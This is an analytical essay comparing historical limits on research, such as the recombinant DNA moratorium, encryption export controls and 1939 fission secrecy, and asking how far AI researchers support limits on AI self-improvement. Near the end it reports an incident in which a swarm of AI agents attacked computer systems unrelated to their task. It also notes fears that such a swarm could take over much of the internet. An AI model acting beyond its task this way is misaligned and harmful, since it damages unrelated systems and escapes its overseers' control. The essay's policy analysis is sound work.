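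People still cite this decision as establishing that code is speech, but it is not a binding precedent. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in an order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the government relaxed the rules first. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce parts of the remaining rules (McCullagh, 2003). The court did not decide whether those rules were constitutional. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein lost on standing, meaning he no longer had enough at stake to sue.

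Junger's case produced the appeals ruling that still stands. He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that a printed chapter of his textbook needed no licence, but that an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that national security interests can outweigh that protection, but did not decide whether they did in this case. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules. Junger then settled. In a statement reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he said he did not want to risk the victory he had.

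The government therefore never suffered a final defeat in court. The blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) argues that officials deliberately avoided one by easing the rules whenever judges seemed about to strike them down and by promising not to prosecute the people who sued. The timing fits this explanation, although officials were also under pressure from elsewhere. Karn, Bernstein and Junger all asked the government whether they needed a licence, then went to court instead of posting their code.

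### Why the controls ended

The government gave way in stages, as Diffie and Landau describe:

| Date | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for some products with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Most civilian encryption moves from the State Department to the Commerce Department |
| 1997–98 | Companies can export 56-bit DES products if they promise to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys |
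| September 1998 | Freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits |
| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering. Retail products need a single review, and publishers of open-source code need only notify the government |
| July 2000 | No licence for exports to the European Union and several other close partners |

The 1996 transfer of encryption export licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department changed less than it seemed to. The officials who had handled the licences moved with the work. Commerce normally exempted software that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but it did not exempt encryption.

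Researchers had opposed the controls since 1977, but for most of that time they achieved little beyond protecting their own right to publish. Then, in the 1990s, the internet gave millions of people a reason to want encryption, and American companies stood to lose sales if they couldn't supply it. From 1996 members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls, and in 1999 one bill passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Before the full House could vote, he announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which let it keep the power to change them again.

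Foreign competition was a weaker reason to relax export controls than the companies claimed, at least at first. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But a government study that year found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in, and the National Research Council found serious weaknesses in many of the foreign products it examined. One British program accepted keys of a single character. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better, but customers trusted the big American brands. Foreign competition was a more serious threat by the end of the decade. Europeans had learned of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and many of them suspected it of commercial spying. European governments freed most of their own encryption trade in June 2000, which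 explains the American change in July but not the earlier one in January.

Even the armed forces had begun to need looser export controls. They wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into it unless they could sell the same product abroad.

Commerce and the internet were probably the main causes of repeal, but researchers affected its timing and terms. They had invented the methods that companies wanted to sell, and they discredited the official limit by breaking 40-bit keys in public. Their lawsuits probably shaped part of the new rules. When Gore announced the change in September 1999, Shari Steele of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that it would help companies with mass-market products while officials would still review source code before export. The rules issued in January 2000 let people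 publish open-source code after only notifying the government. Companies selling closed products had little need for that concession, but Bernstein and Junger were seeking something very similar in court. Open-source software was also becoming a business by then, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for it.

### What the delay was worth

The government's best argument is that it never expected the controls to work permanently. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that in the long run they expected to lose much of their ability to intercept messages. The government intended the controls to delay that loss and to show it what companies were developing.

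The export controls had some success in limiting the use of encryption. A significant share of the messages intercepted around the world in the mid-1990s was still unencrypted. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so weakening their products affected nearly everybody. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to a "nontrivial" extent. Even Diffie and Landau concede that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Researchers could publish good methods, but companies put them into the software that most people used, and the government could control those companies without the researchers' cooperation.

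Nobody can say how many years the controls delayed the spread of encryption, because few Americans used it either, though they could legally buy any kind. The council thought that public indifference and the export rules were probably both responsible for the low use. The most powerful foreign governments had their own strong codes, so the extra intelligence from the controls must have come mainly from less capable targets.

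Inman's later comments weaken the case for the controls he once defended. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted encryption much more slowly than he had feared because "there was no demand" for it outside governments. If so, the controls explain less of the delay. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies' information. Landau, in *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), describes how the NSA also changed its approach from the mid-1990s, moving from delaying the use of cryptography in private networks to helping secure them, though it promoted an insecure algorithm in the 2000s.

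Hellman still thinks the country needed public cryptography, but he is troubled by how he decided to fight for it. He recalled that at the height of the dispute he stopped asking what was right, because he saw that he would never have a greater effect on society.

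## Was it buy-in that made the difference?

At first sight, the four cases suggest that whether researchers obey a limit depends on whether they support it. Biologists backed the recombinant DNA moratorium and kept to it, while cryptographers fought the export controls until the government largely gave them up.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function virology | Heritable genome editing | Encryption exports |
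|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-in | High among leaders, weaker at the bench | Split, with more support for the researchers' own pause than for the government's | Near-universal on "not yet", divided over a formal moratorium | Very low, even among companies that complied |
| Who imposed the rule | Leading biologists, then NIH | Flu researchers, then the White House | Summit organisers and some national governments | The US government |
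| Duration | Seven months, then guidelines that NIH soon loosened | One year, then just over three years, then new limits from 2025 | Since 2015, with no end date | About fifty years |
| Sanction | Loss of standing, then loss of grants | Loss of standing, then loss of grants | Loss of standing, and prison in some countries | Prison, fines, loss of export rights |
| Commercial stakes | Low in 1974, high by 1977 | Low | Low at first, rising since 2025 | Very high by the 1990s |
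| Visibility of the work | Low until publication | Low, with results that are hard to predict | Low until a birth | High, since products and code were public |
| Known violations | None of the moratorium, two of the guidelines | None that both sides accept | One project, three children | Many by publishers of free software, according to critics of the controls |
| Displacement | Little known, though Cline treated patients abroad | Nobody has counted | Some companies have looked at other countries | Foreign partners added the encryption |
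| Outcome | Held until evidence of safety arrived | No open defiance, constant disputes over scope | Broken within three years, but still not accepted practice | Slowed the spread of encryption, then largely ended |

The cases in the two middle columns don't fit the pattern. Geneticists agreed almost unanimously that nobody should make edited babies yet, but one researcher did it anyway. Virologists never agreed about the limits on their work, but nobody openly defied the funding pause. The software companies are another exception, because they disliked the export rules but followed them carefully.

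Even if one of the possible causes in the table's first six rows matched the outcome in all four cases, that would prove little. If each were a simple yes or no and had no effect on compliance, any one of them would still have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the six did so would be about 32%. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember a research limit because scientists quarrelled over it or somebody broke it.

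### Support for limits that cost little

Researchers may support a limit because they lose little by it, and obey it for the same reason. Support and compliance would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The dispute over human cloning shows how much researchers' support for a prohibition can depend on what they would have to give up. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton asked privately funded scientists not to clone human beings while an ethics commission studied the matter. The American biotechnology industry's trade association declared a moratorium at once, and several scientific societies adopted five-year ones. The next year the Senate took up a bill that would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by the Dolly method, even for research. Drug companies, medical organisations and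 research groups campaigned against the bill, and a filibuster blocked it, as Herzog and Parson recount.

Nobody was close to cloning a person in 1997, so the voluntary moratoria required their supporters to give up almost nothing. The bill, however, would have stopped work they valued. Since nobody could yet produce a cloned baby, neither the moratoria nor the support for them should be credited with preventing such births.

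Governments behave in a similar way. The United States stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1970 because it had cheaper ways to dispose of it. When other countries adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping in 1983, the United States observed it and gave up little by doing so.

This explanation fits the recombinant DNA moratorium well, since Berg's committee asked biologists to defer only two types of experiment for several months. But ease of compliance and buy-in are not entirely rival explanations. The committee's members understood the field and wanted the moratorium to succeed, and they may have kept it narrow for that reason. If so, their support improved compliance by making the rule easy to follow.

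### Support that arrives afterwards

A prohibition that works can also create support. When Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, American rules protecting human research subjects were about two decades old, and investigators already took them for granted and believed they ultimately strengthened research. A survey of medical researchers that year would have found strong support and good compliance. But many of those researchers had trained under the rules, so their support was partly a result of the rules' success.

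Herzog and Parson describe a similar process among states, in which a moratorium that lasts long enough can become normal practice without any formal agreement. When they wrote in 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, although no comprehensive test ban was in force.

Memory can also exaggerate support. Herzog and Parson write that all researchers complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium, but they rely on recollections that Berg and Maxine Singer published at least twenty years later. Both had helped start the process, so they had reason to remember it as a success.

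Berg and his colleagues signed their letter calling for the moratorium before anyone had complied with it, so the moratorium's success cannot explain their support. That success might explain why so many biologists later recalled having been in favour.

### Physicists try to keep a secret

Physicists who kept quiet about nuclear fission gave up much more than biologists did in 1974, because they risked losing credit for some of the century's most important discoveries. They restricted only publication, not research, but one group could still undermine the arrangement by publishing its results.

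When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. If enough of them split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps.

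Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), explains why the letter had so little effect. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections in *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay Columbia's papers.

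By early April, Szilard and his friends had also persuaded a rival group in Washington, two leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. They proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but not print the papers. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different and harmless set of neutrons. Joliot decided to publish anyway. He believed in open science, and he feared that his group would lose credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, if others published first. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.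 His group's next paper, on 22 April, overestimated the number of neutrons released and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

Only two groups in the world had been doing the crucial experiment that spring, and most of the physicists Szilard approached had agreed to his plan. It failed because one capable group, Joliot's, refused. Joliot and his colleagues shared Szilard's alarm about Hitler, so their refusal had more to do with doubts about whether others would comply and whether secrecy could work than with the aim of secrecy.

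A similar misjudgement affected Columbia, where George Pegram had to decide whether the university's physicists should publish. Szilard recalled that Rabi told Pegram that a physicist in Illinois already knew their results, which Rabi took as proof that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, in confidence. Weart gives more weight to Joliot's refusal, and adds that Pegram did not know how many people Szilard had won over.

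A year later American physicists succeeded in keeping their fission work secret. War had begun in Europe, but their government offered no help. In April 1940 an admiral suggested to Szilard that the scientists might censor themselves. Some were already doing so. Szilard had held back a paper on how to build a reactor. He now asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it to slow them down and sustain a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram made the same request and the result stayed secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to judge, because the German project had other problems too.

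Individual restraint still left gaps. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission, and were not defying anyone.

Through the National Research Council, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee circulated the papers among its members and told the editors which ones to hold. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as "purely voluntary" and very successful. It also notes that most physicists soon went into war work and had few papers to submit.

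Breit had promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. In March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them, dating from early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, who were among their authors, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

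Physicists' support for secrecy had clearly grown by 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. But other things had changed too. German troops were overrunning France, which removed the chief dissenters, and Breit's committee now reviewed papers before publication. The promise of credit cannot explain the difference, because Szilard had already made that promise in 1939.

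The exceptions are more informative than the overall success, because in both of them whether a gatekeeper stepped in mattered more than the author's opinion. Fermi disagreed with secrecy but withheld his result when Pegram asked him to. McMillan and Abelson had not objected to secrecy, but they published a sensitive result because nobody had checked their paper. The gatekeepers were volunteers, though, so the system depended on editors and committee members who believed in it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists.

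Good compliance also had an unintended effect. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review* and took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

### Embryo research without federal money

American embryo research was the reverse of the 1939 case, because researchers obeyed bans on federal funding that many of them thought unwise. The one possible breach that Cook-Deegan knew of involved Mark Hughes, who lost his federal funding after some of his research turned out to overlap with federally funded work. Nobody had disclosed whether he had broken a rule.

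Researchers could obey the bans and continue their work if they found other funding. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause in Congress's yearly spending bills, forbids federal funding for creating human embryos for research or for research that destroys them. In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell, but obtaining them usually requires destroying an embryo. NIH concluded that it could fund research on such cells if they had been obtained with other money, as *International Stem Cell Collaboration* explains. President George W. Bush then limited federal support to cells that scientists had obtained before 9 August 2001. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on a stem cell institute, according to *Stepping Into and Out of the Void*.

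Congress never expected the bans to keep researchers away from embryos, so they did not fail when that research continued. Cook-Deegan writes that lawmakers knew the same work would go on with private money. The bans kept taxpayers' money out of it, which also moved it beyond federal oversight. In 2021, *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reported that the United States still had no central authority over human embryo research and no federal requirement for institutions to review it, apart from research intended for treatments regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Gitschier's *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the law professor Hank Greely agreed with an interviewer that American fertility clinics were "almost entirely" unregulated.

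Some researchers did have to stop. Herzog and Parson report that the restrictions particularly harmed early research on stem cells, which was too far from a saleable treatment to attract private investors. A funding ban therefore worked best where the government was the only likely funder, whatever researchers thought of the ban.

A rule that applied to private clinics had a very different effect. Around 2000, some clinics were injecting material from young donors' eggs into the eggs of older women to improve their chances of pregnancy. The donor material included mitochondria, so a child might inherit DNA from a third person. In 2001 the FDA claimed authority over such procedures and required clinics to apply for permission, as companies do when testing a new drug. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* says that this requirement immediately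 made further research unaffordable for the clinics.

This is probably the clearest comparison in any of the cases, because the clinics presumably did not suddenly change their opinion of the technique. They had ignored a funding ban that did not apply to them, but stopped when a licensing rule did apply. This is only one episode, however, and the article is critical of the FDA and may exaggerate the effect of the paperwork. Doctors were also concerned about abnormalities in some of the early pregnancies.

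### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Its tens of thousands of employees worked at dozens of sites on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Soviet scientists also used recombinant DNA methods while biologists elsewhere were observing their moratorium.

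The treaty had no inspectors, but the state could have defeated most other safeguards too. A violator in an ordinary laboratory has to hide from the authorities, whereas at Biopreparat the authorities paid for the violation, supplied the materials and would have punished anyone who revealed it. The programme continued for well over a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. So many people were involved that even a tiny chance of each one talking should have exposed it quickly. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

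None of this shows what Soviet biologists privately thought of the treaty. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans had a similar programme. If many of his colleagues thought so too, they could have supported a ban in principle and still felt justified in breaking it.

Biopreparat is an imperfect guide to research prohibitions, because the Biological Weapons Convention bound governments and the programme went far beyond research. It does show that scientists' support for a ban in one country gives no protection against a government elsewhere that is determined to break it, though that support may still have helped compliance at home.

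### When a rule can work without support

No case isolates the effect of buy-in, but the 1974 moratorium comes closest to depending on it. Biologists faced no legal penalty, and no funder had threatened their grants, so their restraint must have come from some mixture of support, concern for their reputations, dependence on suppliers and how little they lost by waiting. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. The historians in Issues in Science and Technology argue that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient. That seems right for periods of several years, but the biologists' moratorium apparently was sufficient for its seven months, at least among those it was meant to reach.

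Researchers' support matters less when their work depends on someone else who obeys the rule. The best evidence for this comes from fields with a single dominant funder. Embryo researchers and virologists both kept to funding limits that many of them opposed. This suggests that they stopped spending federal money on the restricted work, but not necessarily that the work stopped. A funder can quickly lose influence when another appears, as California's stem cell institute shows.

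The evidence on scarce materials and suppliers is thinner. In 1974 the people who controlled the best plasmid and a key enzyme had signed the moratorium letter, so we cannot tell from this case what suppliers would achieve if researchers opposed a prohibition. A better example, from outside research, is Britain's plan to go on dumping radioactive waste during the 1983 moratorium. The government had not changed its mind, but it had to stop when the seafarers' union, a small group whose labour it needed, refused to handle the waste.

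Breit's committee worked in much the same way. Gatekeepers reduce the number of people who have to support a rule, but some gatekeepers still have to be willing to refuse. A few committed suppliers could plausibly stop research that most scientists in a field wanted to do, but none of these cases demonstrates it.

People can also comply with a prohibition they don't support when their work is visible, as software companies did when they sold their products openly and needed the government's approval for the next one. The evidence that these companies complied is strong, but it comes from a single industry, and we can infer little from it about work that researchers can hide.

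### When support is not enough

A government that sponsors prohibited work can defeat a rule that scientists elsewhere support. Biopreparat is one example, and Russia's conduct during the dumping moratorium is another. Soviet ships had routinely dumped waste while officials denied it, and in October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister pointed out that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined. Russia dropped its plans to continue only after Japan promised to help pay for a processing plant. These examples all come from the Soviet Union and Russia, so they don't show how often state sponsorship defeats a rule.

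The evidence that one capable defector can be enough is stronger, because the consequences of the 1939 defection are easy to trace. After Joliot's group published, Columbia gave up its attempt at secrecy, and scientists elsewhere went to their governments. He Jiankui's experiment had no such effect on other scientists. Many of the physicists were willing to hold back only if everybody did, while most geneticists did not want to make edited babies yet.

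A widely supported rule can also fail when witnesses say nothing. Some people knew about the insulin experiment in San Francisco, the pregnancies in He Jiankui's experiment and Biopreparat long before the public did. In the first two cases, many of them accepted the rule. Their silence let the violations continue, but these cases don't show how often witnesses keep quiet, because a colleague who talks a researcher out of a forbidden experiment, or reports it early enough to stop it, may leave no public record.

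## How far do AI researchers support limits on AI self-improvement?

AI researchers are arguing about limits on AI self-improvement after it has partly begun, whereas physicists argued about secrecy in 1939 before anyone had produced a chain reaction. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, reports that its staff were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

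Code output is an imperfect measure of research progress, since engineers can ship far more code without learning much more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress directly and found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also said by then that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. People still direct the work, and Amodei wrote at the end of the month that AI could not yet build its own successors without them, though he thought it might be able to in the near future.

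People worry about a runaway process in which each AI model shortens the time needed to build the next, which goes further than a one-time doubling of speed. If each new model took six months instead of twelve, ten of them would take five years. But if the first took twelve months and each model then halved the time needed for the next, all ten would arrive in just under two years. Nobody knows whether AI research can speed up like that, and much of the disagreement about limits comes from different guesses about whether it can.

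A researcher who favours "slowing down" might hold any of the first three of these positions:

- Companies should stop using AI to improve AI now, either for good or until someone shows that it is safe.
- Companies may continue, but only within agreed limits or while their safety measures keep up.
- Governments should develop the means to slow AI down later, and nobody has to slow down yet.
- AI self-improvement needs no special limit.

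### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open statement, appeared on 29 July, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan also signed.

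The signatories warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a ban or a pause, or promise to slow their own work. The statement therefore belongs to the third position, although some signatories want more.

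*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of a profession's opinion than the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which had eleven signatories, all of them prominent. Most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are not famous. But the statement does not give the total number of researchers at the companies, so it does not show what share signed. To use two invented totals, the share would be at most 28% if the companies employed 5,000 researchers and at most 9% if they employed 15,000. The signatories also include executives, such as DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the statement.

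Signers risked little. The request was addressed to a government, and several companies' leaders had signed it themselves, so a junior employee had little reason to fear the boss's disapproval. The biotechnology industry's 1997 moratorium on human cloning also required little sacrifice, and support for it fell away when a bill threatened work that companies valued.

Like the wording from the 2015 summit on gene editing, this wording also suited people who wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Jasjeet Sekhon of DeepMind wrote about capturing the benefits of "the coming intelligence explosion" while managing its risks. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse. These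 three would probably vote differently on an actual limit.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter even if the government did nothing. In 1939 Joliot published partly because he doubted that other physicists would hold back, but an AI researcher can now look up which people at rival companies share her worry.

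### Twenty-five interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of what researchers think. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly saw it as making other risks worse, because it would speed up every other dangerous capability and leave institutions less time to adapt.

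The 80% figure is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Among everyone invited, the share who agree could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of the 157 people who did not take part. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the interviews alone cannot narrow the range much. Ten participants also came through professional connections or other participants' recommendations, which may have favoured people already interested in the subject. Even so, the study is larger than the two earlier interview studies it cites, which had eight and five participants.

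In interviews, participants agreed about the risk but split over whether to set "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses them. Even supporters saw problems. One is that a line has to be precise to be enforceable, but a precise line, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger. Another is that, as a researcher at a frontier company said, it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were obeying. Participants also worried about drawing a line too early, which would block useful work, or too late to be useful.

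A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes many rules in the earlier cases. Germany's embryo law was too rigid to accommodate a treatment its drafters had not foreseen, but that rigidity also meant nobody could persuade a prosecutor to make an exception.

According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as compulsory reporting of how far a company has automated its research. The detailed results count only five participants who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without prompting. These findings are compatible, because someone may favour transparency without preferring it to a threshold, but the count of five is the better measure of how many would choose reporting instead of a limit. Researchers also give up less under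 transparency measures, because they can continue their work as long as they report it.

Another weakness of the study is that one author developed the categories alone, Claude sorted participants into some of them, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. This matters little for the quotations, but quite a lot for claims such as participants being "split".

### Companies and universities

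Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, and several said that their leaders encouraged it. The academics were more sceptical, and some had hardly thought about it. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Researchers at the companies thought they had better evidence because they had watched their own models improve for several years and had seen confident predictions of failure proved wrong. The academics could reply that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and that a company that depends on investors has reason to exaggerate what it is building. Both explanations are probably partly right. A year after the interviews, METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, which supports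 the company researchers, at least on whether AI would soon be useful in research.

The pattern is roughly the reverse of the one in virology, where working virologists led the opposition to limits. Most of the people doing the restricted AI work would be company employees, and they seem more worried than researchers outside companies. A limit might therefore start with more support among the people it restricts. But these employees, unlike most academics, have salaries, shares and careers that depend on the work, and some of the sharpest objections to red lines came from them.

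### Why some researchers oppose limits

Some researchers think limits would address an imaginary problem. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power in 11. An AI system that proposes a thousand experiments is of limited use to a company with enough chips to run ten. Suppose experiments take up 40% of a research project's time and AI cannot speed them up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

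This is a serious argument, and it is compatible with a doubling of speed. Its weak point is the assumption that the 40% stays fixed. AI might choose better experiments, so that researchers need fewer, and companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient. A PhD student also told Field and colleagues that current language models could not produce groundbreaking ideas, but that objection looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

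Other opponents accept that AI will automate AI research but do not expect a sudden crisis. One frontier researcher thought change would be gradual and people would see it coming. Another said the world might reach a threshold that looks alarming today and find it was "not that big of a deal". On this view, a ban would do harm by delaying medicines and other benefits, and a fixed limit would soon look silly. NIH's 1976 guidelines are a good precedent for this argument, but NIH could loosen them once biologists had evidence that the bacteria were harmless. It is harder to say which experiment would show that an AI system can safely design its successor.

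Participants also objected to the means of enforcement. Some thought a real limit would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. People can hold this view and still greatly fear self-improvement, so opposition to limits does not imply a lack of concern about the risk.

Some researchers distrust the companies asking for rules. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June 2026, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Sceptics suspected that talk of dangerous power was a way to impress investors and shape regulation. This is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but it does not show that the risk is small, because a company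 could profit from talking about a danger it sincerely believes in.

How strongly these opponents would resist a limit depends largely on its scope. Someone who thinks AI will never build its own successor unaided loses nothing if the law forbids it. But companies also use AI to write data-filtering code, and one participant pointed out that even a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, does some optimisation. A rule that covered all of this would turn many indifferent researchers into opponents.

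### China

The evidence about Chinese researchers is very thin. One interviewee, a professor from China, said that when he raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it impossible or years away. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested mainly in making money. Researchers who think an intelligence explosion is impossible or distant might accept a ban as harmless or ignore it as pointless. The professor was speaking in 2025, and opinion may have changed since.

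There is also some evidence of support. Field and colleagues cite a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. It came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The people who agree to such statements are usually senior and may not speak for the staff of Chinese companies.

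### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would favour a pause in AI development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The condition is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it can prevent a pause that everybody wants. Suppose each of five leading companies will stop once two others have. All five are willing to stop, but none does because none will go first. This is Granovetter's threshold model with restraint spreading instead of defection, and the number of companies that stop stays at zero unless an agreement or a government starts the process.

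In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

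Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

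*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a federal law that would include a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

If a company trains a leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16%, while a 90-day wait could double it. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A fixed wait has the advantage of mattering more as research accelerates. If the cycle shrank to 28 days, the same 14-day wait could lengthen it by half.

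### OpenAI's yardstick and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Amodei's waiting period instead concerns what companies do with models.

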